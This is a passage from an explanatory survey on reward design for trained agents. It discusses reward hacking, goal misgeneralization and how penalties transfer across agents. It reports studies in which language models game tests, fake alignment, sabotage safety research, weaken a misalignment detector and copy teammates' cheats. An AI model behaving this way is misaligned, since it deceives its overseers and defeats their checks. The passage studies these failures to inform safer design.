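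The larger result is also harder to interpret because the preferences came from the same frozen model that the policy started from. That model scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text, so the relaxed correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a stronger KL penalty would. The experiment included no comparison that could distinguish this effect from other explanations.

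Some of the wins may also reflect caution. The judge's instructions penalized confident falsehoods, and the relaxed policy sometimes declined to answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the standard policy answered about 2%, while the relaxed one replied that it couldn't provide that information. It also couldn't name the United Arab Emirates from a simple description, which the other two policies could. All three scored about 49% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

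The experiment ran on a laptop in about ten hours. It shows that the method can work with a language model, but not that collapse is common in large RLHF systems or that this correction is the best remedy.

### Who moves first?

Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, while Wang and colleagues, like Chakraborty and colleagues, make the reward model or its provider the leader. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two other methods with the policy as leader, STA-RLHF and SPAC. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies. The leader writes an answer, which the follower sees and tries to improve on. Unlike the leader that mixed Up and Down, this one gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower responds to the actual answer rather than to the probabilities.

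Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, decide between these orders by comparing how often each side adapts. Strategic classification studies people who change their behavior to get a better decision from an algorithm, such as loan applicants who open credit cards to raise their credit scores. The slower side leads because the faster side has time to respond fully between the slower side's moves. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, and the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted.

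The side that sets the rule does not always benefit from leading. In a one-dimensional version of an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a company predicts an outcome by multiplying a measured feature by a coefficient. The correct coefficient is 1 if nobody manipulates the feature, but each person can inflate theirs by up to 2 to raise their prediction.

| Who leads | Inflation | Coefficient | Company's loss | People's gain in prediction |
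|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the company commits first, people inflate as much as they can, so it has to give the feature a very small coefficient. When people move first, they hold back because they know that more inflation would lower the coefficient, and both sides do better. This result depends partly on the company's formula having no constant term, since a constant term could subtract a uniform inflation. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, in a logistic regression where only people with an unfavorable true label can manipulate their features, neither side does worse when people move first. With other objectives, either side may prefer either order.

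For RLHF, the order determines what the designer has to optimize. If the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains almost to its best response, the reward model leads, and the designer should choose it for the behavior it will produce, as in the earlier bilevel methods. Refitting it to the latest ratings does not account for that behavior. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps per round, so their reward model changed more slowly than the policy, but they fitted it to the previous policy's answers without anticipating how the next policy would respond.

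If the designer instead retrains the reward model almost completely after each small policy update, the policy leads. The designer then mainly decides which answers to have rated, how much old data to keep, how large to make the reward model, and whether to add a steering correction to the policy's training. In the language model experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy and the reward model both updated once every four prompts, so neither had time to settle and the leader-follower model described the training only roughly.

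Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, develop algorithms for both orders, which learn from demonstrations and rankings. They refit the reward to the policy's current behavior when the policy leads, and update it cautiously on the whole history of behavior when the reward leads. They say the two have complementary strengths when conditions change. Keeping all past data similarly makes the reward model in RLHF change more slowly, since if rounds are equal in size, the tenth round adds only a tenth of the data. This slowing may be part of why keeping past data prevented collapse in the simulation.

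Fast retraining catches errors sooner, but it also gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to manipulate the updates. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage, then returned once fares had risen. The algorithm responded correctly to data that the drivers had created to raise fares. A designer who retrains often should therefore check whether the agent's outputs are good in themselves or only useful for shifting the next reward model.

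## Do trained AI systems respond to rewards as the model assumes?

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward, and an agent must plan for future reward to manipulate its next reward model. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee that it will do either. Reinforcement learning makes a network's higher-scoring attempts more likely, so the reward selects among behaviors the network already produces at least occasionally. The result also depends on how the network starts out, what it happens to try and which situations it trains in.

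### Behaviors the agent never tries

Suppose that before training, the coding agent does honest work (reward 5) in about 99% of attempts and prints the expected answers (hack B, reward 8) in about 1%. It would delete the tests (hack A, reward 10) only once in a billion attempts, so in a million training attempts it will almost certainly never try A. Hack B scores above average whenever it occurs, so training makes it more common until it replaces honest work. Hack A is still the best response, but the designer gets −20 from B instead of −10 from A, and a penalty on A would not change that outcome.

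A penalty can also come too late. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the agent already uses hack B every time, a penalty of 4 cuts the reward of every attempt from 8 to 4. Honest work would earn 5, but the agent never tries it, so all the scores are equal and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this kind of saturation in models that had learned to hack nearly 100% of the time and whose updates had shrunk almost to zero.

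Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw the effect of exploration directly. They trained four open models on synthetic documents about three coding hacks, then rewarded them for passing tests. The two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four learned to use them, despite an instruction in the same prompt not to. Hacking can also grow out of control during reinforcement learning if a model picked it up in earlier training, according to *Countdown-Code*.

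### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

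The reward here was correct, so a better proxy would not have helped. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and they still would have if the coin were worth twice as much. The network's learning tendencies determined which behavior it learned. Changing the data did help. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often.

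The policies need not earn exactly the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Monsters were almost always around during its 25-step training episodes, so shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. In another example, an agent had learned to follow an expert to a series of targets. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the targets in the wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated negative rewards, doing worse than if it had acted at random.

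### Is reward the agent's goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued more generally that there is no reason to expect a system trained with rewards to seek them. Suppose a designer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is mostly processing information about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, training has never strengthened a decision to go after the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to do so.

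Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that care about reward, because training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most humans want many other things more. Some theorems guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, but they require more exploration than any real agent can survive. Turner therefore advises designers to ask what each reward will reinforce instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximize.

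In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first policy. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, preferred the weaker claim that an agent "won't necessarily" maximize reward. He suggested that an agent might avoid experiences that would stop it caring about the task. Christiano answered that this incomplete exploration could protect such an agent only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. That is a strong condition, and the coding agent's reward does not meet it.

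In 2023 Turner narrowed the claim to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment. He still maintains that language models that reward-hack are finding unintended ways to satisfy a test, which is different from valuing the reward signal itself. But he has withdrawn one argument, that networks cannot come to pursue reward early in training because they have not yet learned what it is. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start.

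Much of this dispute doesn't affect bilevel design, because the designer mainly needs to know what training produces. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers an unfinished task with reward to a finished task without it. The coding agent can learn to fake its answers without having that preference.

### Two ways to keep the inner problem

One reply to the objection is to drop the best response altogether. The optimal reward problem already replaces it with whatever a learning algorithm produces. For a trained network, the designer can write the other influences into the formula:

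$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\,U\big(A(r;\,\theta_0, D, \omega)\big)\,\big].$$

Here θ₀ is the network's starting point, D is the training situations, including any prompts, and ω is the random events of a training run. This problem makes sense whether or not the network wants anything. U has to measure behavior in the situations where the designer will use the agent, which may differ from D. A has no simple formula, so the designer usually has to train agents to see what a reward does. The designer can also choose θ₀ and D. For example, the random coins changed D but not r.

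Another reply is that an agent may behave as if it maximized some reward, whatever happens inside it. But this is true of every system, since any behavior maximizes a reward given only for that behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare how probable the observed behavior is if the system is an "agent" that pursues one of a range of possible rewards, and if it is a "device" that just follows some policy. The system counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes the behavior more probable.

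For example, suppose the coin is on the left in ten test levels and the system goes right every time. If the system is an agent that heads for its goal 95% of the time, and its goal is equally likely to be the coin or the right-hand end, the probability of this behavior is about 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.30. If it is a device whose choice in each level is arbitrary, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The behavior is therefore about 300 times more probable under the agent explanation, and nearly all of that probability comes from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The result depends on which rewards and devices the test allows, and Langosco and colleagues calculated it only for a small gridworld.

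### Testing whether language models follow the grader

A language model's stated reasons don't reliably show whether it pursues reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, instead changed what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents implying that graders reward one coding style while another group, such as users, prefers a different one. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model that ignores graders would have a gap of zero or less.

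The gap tended to grow as OpenAI's o3 went through reinforcement learning without safety training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The gap was 86 points for a GPT-OSS model that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to hack, compared with 33 for the original model. A second hacking model, built on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. Late in the o3 run, the model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task strongly affected whether it kept a promise not to use a restricted tool.

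These results count against the idea that trained models never aim at reward. They don't refute Turner, because a model may follow the grader to achieve some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it follows the grader for that reason or as an end in itself. For a designer, the results mean that a model may respond to its beliefs about the reward as well as to the rewards it has received.

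### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments used to develop Anthropic's Claude models. The model earned reward when its code passed the tests, even if it passed by cheating, and it soon cheated pervasively.

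The effects spread surprisingly far beyond the behavior that the training had rewarded. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to* lists sabotage of safety research, cooperation with hackers, framing colleagues, disrupting monitoring and pretending to be aligned, none of which had been rewarded. In one scenario, a hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it installed a backdoor. The model declined, but in its reasoning it weighed the lost opportunity against the risk of getting caught. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers asked the model for help with the study's own code, and it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

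Additional RLHF training fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Changing the instructions during training had a larger effect. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking led to much more misalignment than prompts that allowed it. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment as China-Linked Group Exploits* reports that presenting hacking as acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by roughly 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

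A model of the agent that includes only the reward cannot explain this result. Permission to hack did not change which code passed the tests, so the best response in training stayed the same, as did the rate of hacking. The likely explanation is that a ban the reward doesn't enforce teaches the model to break rules, while permission removes the link between hacking and wrongdoing. A designer who forbids a hack should therefore also make sure the reward doesn't favor it. Permission doesn't stop the hacking, so it would not help the coding agent's customers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses permission as a backstop for hacks that slip through.

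Jose and Stastny reproduced the main pattern with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, and models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Misalignment did not increase comparably in runs without the loopholes, which suggests that a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack would also prevent the broader misalignment.

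They also tried to permit hacking in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model's answers about hacking were then favorable, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's statements about a reward are therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to training on that reward.

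Other replications are less consistent. In the reward-hacking runs that Golechha and colleagues highlight, misalignment averaged about 2% to 15% across their tests, although the model with the highest average framed a colleague in 71% of trials of one test. A KL penalty made little difference in one Olmo model, where misalignment averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it (β = 0.02). They also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and it failed in at least one run in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), so designers can't count on it to reduce misalignment by 75–90%. However, there is some newer evidence that reward hacking leads to wider misbehavior. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues found that their model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks only after it learned to hack rewards.

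### What depends on exact optimization

Suppose training brings the coding agent close to its best response, so that its average reward is at most 0.2 below the maximum. If honest work earns 5 and each hack earns 5 − g, the agent can hack in at most a fraction 0.2/g of its attempts. The worst case for the designer is that every hack is B:

| Penalties on A and B | Gap g | Most hacking possible | Lowest true utility |
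|---|---|---|---|
| 5.01 and 3.01 | 0.01 | 100% | −20 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 9 and 7 | 4 | 5% | 4.7 |

The first pair of penalties makes honest work the only best response, but it doesn't guarantee honest work from an agent that only approximately optimizes its reward. The same weakness affects results that rely on adding just enough reward, such as the smallest bonuses in Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, and any solution that depends on the agent breaking ties in the designer's favor. Banihashem and colleagues' method is more robust because it requires every policy within a chosen distance of the optimum to avoid the forbidden actions.

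A penalty on one hack can shift the agent to another even if the agent doesn't optimize exactly, provided that training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely and the agent sometimes tries the other hack. An incomplete proxy can also do harm before the agent maximizes it. In the two-attribute example, the designer is worse off than at the start once the agent has moved more than 2 units. Only the prediction that every missing attribute ends at its floor requires the agent to reach the maximum.

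The bounds in the table apply only to situations like those in training. The CoinRun agent was close to optimal in such situations but ran past the coin in others. Two models that hacked at the same rate behaved very differently outside their coding tasks. A designer therefore has to test the trained agent in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions.

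## Why do penalties tuned to one agent fail on another?

Designers often tune a penalty on one model and keep it for its successor, or test it on simulated people before applying it to real ones. The new agent may respond differently because it can do more, chooses among its options differently, or learns differently.

### A more capable agent

Penalties of 6 on hack A and 4 on hack B kept the coding agent honest until it discovered hack C, which earns 7. Suppose that C means altering the program that reports the test results, that only stronger models can manage it, and that it gives the designer −30. Stronger models may also do honest work better, which changes the comparison again:

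| Agent and task | Reward for honest work | Best hack after penalties | Agent's response | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 5 | 4 (A or B) | Honest work | 6 |
| Agent that can do C | 5 | 7 (C) | Hack C | −30 |
| Agent that can do C and works better | 8 | 7 (C) | Honest work | 9 |
| The same agent on a harder task | 6 | 7 (C) | Hack C | −30 |

The penalties are the same in every row. No number of tests on the original agent would reveal a flaw in them, because that agent never produces C. A stronger agent hacks only if the best hack within its reach scores higher than the honest work it can do, so extra capability can either cause hacking or prevent it. A harder task can bring the hack back even if the agent stays the same.

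A more capable agent can also weaken the penalty on a hack the designer already knows about. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 5 and hack B earns 8. If a check catches every use of B, a penalty of 4 cuts its reward to 4, which is less than honest work earns. If a stronger agent disguises B so well that the check catches only half the cases, the average penalty falls to 2 and B earns 6. The designer would then need a penalty above 6 to make honest work the better choice.

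### Noisy and short-sighted agents

Two agents with the same abilities may still choose differently. With penalties of 6 and 4, honest work has a margin of 1 over the hacks for the original coding agent. If the agent chooses by the softmax rule with λ = 0.25, that margin is enough. The agent works honestly 96% of the time, and the designer's average utility is 5.3. With λ = 1, the same margin is far too small. The agent works honestly only 58% of the time, and the designer's average utility falls to −2.9.

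A short-sighted agent gives little weight to a penalty that arrives late. Suppose hack B immediately earns 3 more than honest work, and a reviewer finds the hack and imposes the penalty of 4 ten steps later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 discounts the penalty to 3.62, so it works honestly. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 discounts it to 0.43, so it hacks. Deterring the second agent would take a penalty of about 28.

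### A different learning algorithm

Engineers often choose the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well rewards still work when such settings change. They used a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid from the optimal reward experiments, where the designer wants as many steps without hunger as possible. A reward there consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

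They trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards with Q-learning for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. One reward gave 0.1 to an agent that was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. In 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,000 of the 400,000 steps without hunger, while the more far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, spent about 13,000. A designer who tuned rewards for the far-sighted agents would have rejected this one.

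The researchers then ranked the rewards by performance under each setting and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They repeated the comparison for Q-learning and three algorithms that train neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN), using 107 rewards from a study of experts.

| Comparison | Rewards | Rank correlation |
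|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it also does so at 0.8 in roughly 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The correlation is partly this low because each score averages only ten agents, and chance differences between runs pull it toward zero. But noise does not explain all of it, since in 16 of 18 direct tests with up to 1,000 runs each, the best reward for one setting significantly beat a leading reward from another.

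The largest gap between algorithms came from a reward that scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. In 30 further runs the gap shrank, as expected for a case picked for being extreme, but it was still large, at about 139,000 against 15,000. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's own goal, so tuning would have gained nothing.

### How experts tune their rewards

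Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid. Every algorithm could learn with the designer's own goal as the reward, yet 97% of the experts added something to it. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that one of their discarded rewards beat the final one on at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. But a lead of 20,000 points out of a million on just one algorithm is enough to count as overfitting, so some of the 15 cases may be luck.

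The other main result does not depend on that threshold. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the designer's goal as a policy computed from the goal itself. For 16 of the 30 experts (53%), the policy did worse in at least one layout of food and water. One expert reasoned that being hungry and thirsty is worst, that being neither is best, and that quenching thirst matters more than eating. This expert's reward gave 0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. 83% of the experts judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a lifetime.

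A mistake of this kind can stay hidden when the agent learns slowly, because it may never discover that drinking forever yields the most reward, but a better optimizer will discover it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward down twice, once as the definition of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, so that an engineer who changes the algorithm knows which version to retune. They studied only one small grid, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

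### Abrupt switches as networks grow

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides early evidence on the role of capability itself by keeping the reward fixed and varying the agent. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Five proxies led to lower true utility, and for four of those, the drop came with an abrupt change in behavior at some network size.

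In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other drivers a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars and merging slows all of them from 30 to 28 meters per second. If the car stops instead, 19 cars travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 28.5. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward than merging, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

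Two of the other traffic proxies set a penalty too low. Underpenalizing lane changes caused an abrupt switch to worse behavior as networks grew, while underpenalizing acceleration did no harm at any size tested. So an undersized penalty may be safe on every agent or only up to a certain network size, and designers can't tell which from results on small networks. They can't tell from a good correlation between the proxy and the true utility either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks where hacking appeared.

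Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors meant to flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

The evidence is mixed. In the Atari game, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points, which was the true goal. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a loss because they defined true utility as cost, though many patients would not consider it one.

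### Different language models on the same tasks

If capability alone drove hacking, the strongest language models would hack the most. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, with shortcuts available. One job, extracting certain records from a large log file, takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 finished it in two by finding a file of precomputed answers that the instructions never mentioned and copying them. Each job also came in a hard version, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly.

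| Model | Jobs completed | Hacking, standard version | Hacking, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of jobs, but only o3 hacked on the standard versions. The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero hacked about 23 times as often as V3, with a similar gap in all four families of jobs. This is good evidence that later training greatly affects how often a model hacks. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in everything that happened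 after initial training.

Hacking rose on the hard versions for all 13 models, although the increases for the models that started at zero are too small to be significant individually. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. This matches the last row of the coding example, where a harder task lowers the reward for honest work but leaves the hack just as attractive. A designer who tests penalties on easy tasks will therefore tend to underestimate hacking on hard ones.

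The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute accidentally misconfigured, leaving no honest solution. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that training methods substantially affect cheating.

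Newer results also count against a simple link between capability and hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the tracker's results. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain differences as large as those between Gemini 3.8 Flash and its successors.

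These comparisons don't contradict Pan and colleagues, who changed the size of the network but kept the reward and the training method fixed. Developers change all three between commercial models, and they may also train directly against cheating. A designer who scales up a network under an old reward should therefore expect the kind of switch seen on the highway ramp, but one who buys a newer model has to test whether it hacks more or less, because its capability doesn't predict this.

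A lower rate of hacking may also hide a larger loss. Suppose one agent hacks 10% of the time, and the designer's utility is −20 when it hacks and 6 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. A stronger agent hacks only 2% of the time, but its hacks have wider effects and lower the designer's utility to −200, so the average is 1.9. AISI raises the same concern about models that cheat no more often than before but in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

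### The same model in different company

Even one model can behave like several different agents, depending on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of these agents, 94% copied the cheat when it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

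The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' submissions to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A penalty tuned on agents working alone may therefore fail in a team, because once one agent discovers a hack, the others can copy it, and publicly rejecting the hack may even help spread it.

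### A tax tuned to simulated workers

Taxes are penalties on income, and setting them is a bilevel problem because people respond by changing how much they work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) optimized a tax policy against simulated workers and then tried it on people. In their simulation, four workers of unequal skill gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Each worker learns to maximize a utility that rises with coins and falls with labor. A planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. It learns to maximize equality times productivity, where equality is 1 if everyone has the same wealth and 0 if one worker has everything. The planner and workers are neural networks trained at the same time.

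Against simulated workers, the learned policy beat the strongest alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, by 16%, even though the workers learned to avoid some of the tax by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next. Compared with no taxes, the policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) recovered the optimal tax that economic theory predicts in simpler one-step economies. The outer loop therefore works well when the agents are the ones it trained with.

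For the trial on people, the researchers recruited US participants online in groups of four and paid them according to their results in the game. They kept the rates of one tax schedule from the simulations but had to divide the income limits of its brackets by three, because people produced less than the simulated workers. They also removed trading, because they could not build a usable interface for it, and made building the only action with a labor cost.

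The learned schedule's 16% advantage over the Saez formula did not carry over. On equality times productivity, it did about as well as the formula, and only its lead over having no taxes was statistically significant. It did significantly better than every alternative on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer participants, although the planner had not trained on that measure. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 games because total output was very low, often after connection problems. Excluding games by their outcome could also have removed some in which the participants' own behavior caused the low output.

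Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped one another in corners. The simulated workers had learned that blocking wasted time they could spend on building and trade. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lack of trading and partly to a common human intuition that hoarding resources is advantageous.

The trial changed the game as well as the agents, so it can't establish that the results differed because people are a different kind of agent. In the simulation, part of the learned policy's advantage came from trade, because skilled builders bought more materials from poorer workers than they did under the Saez formula. The trial had no trading, so that benefit could not have appeared with any agents. The researchers had also picked a schedule that was only competitive with the Saez formula in simulation,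 so it may never have had a 16% lead. Running simulated workers under the trial's rules would help to separate the effect of changing the agents from that of changing the game.

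## How can a reward be designed when the agent is not fully known?

Instead of tuning a reward to one agent, a designer can look for one that works for a range of agents. Wei and colleagues tailor a separate payment to each agent, but they assume that the designer has an exact model of every one. A designer without such models can describe a set 𝒜 of agents that might turn up, and choose the reward whose worst result is best:

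$$\max_r\; \min_{i \in \mathcal{A}}\; U(\pi_i(r)),$$

where π_i(r) is the policy that agent i adopts under the reward r. The answer depends heavily on the set. Its members may break ties differently, misread the reward, choose noisily, or have options that the designer has never heard of.

### Safety margins

The simplest protection is to make the wanted behavior win by a clear amount. If π is the wanted policy, the designer requires

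$$J(\pi; r) \;\ge\; J(\pi'; r) + m \quad \text{for every unwanted policy } \pi',$$

where m is the margin. An agent that settles on a single policy less than m short of the optimum then has to comply. As before, an agent that mixes policies and loses δ on average can misbehave in at most a fraction δ/m of its attempts.

The formula from Banihashem and colleagues for the smallest change to the rewards also works with several hacks. For the coding agent, whose rewards are 5 for honest work, 10 for hack A and 8 for hack B, the designer lowers both hacks to a common level x and raises honest work to x + m. The right x makes the total taken off the hacks equal to the amount added to honest work:

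$$(10 - x) + (8 - x) = (x + m) - 5.$$

With m = 2, x is 7. The table shows the downside of larger margins, both with this method and with penalties alone. The last column assumes an agent that loses up to 0.2 on average and uses hack B whenever it hacks.

| Margin | New rewards: honest / A / B | Size of the change | Total if the designer uses only penalties | Lowest true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
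| 0 | 7.67 / 7.67 / 7.67 | 3.56 | 8 | −20 |
| 1 | 8.33 / 7.33 / 7.33 | 4.32 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 / 7 / 7 | 5.10 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10.33 / 6.33 / 6.33 | 6.68 | 16 | 4.7 |

The first unit of margin brings most of the benefit. With penalties, each further unit adds 2 to the total penalty, 1 for each hack, so with a long list of hacks, increasing the margin requires much more total penalty. If the penalties may total at most 10, the largest possible margin is 1, and a designer who insists on a margin of 2 has to leave the agent on hack A.

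Raising the reward for honest work, instead of penalizing known hacks, can also deter hacks that are not on the list. Suppose an unlisted hack, C, has a reward of 7. Penalties of 7 on A and 5 on B give honest work a margin of 2 over both, but leave its reward at 5, so an agent that discovers C will switch to it. If the designer instead raises the reward for honest work to 9, honest work also beats C by 2.

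Rarer situations need larger margins. If a hack is possible in only 1% of steps, a margin of 0.02 in the average reward per step requires a margin of 2 in those steps.

### Robust reward design for MDPs

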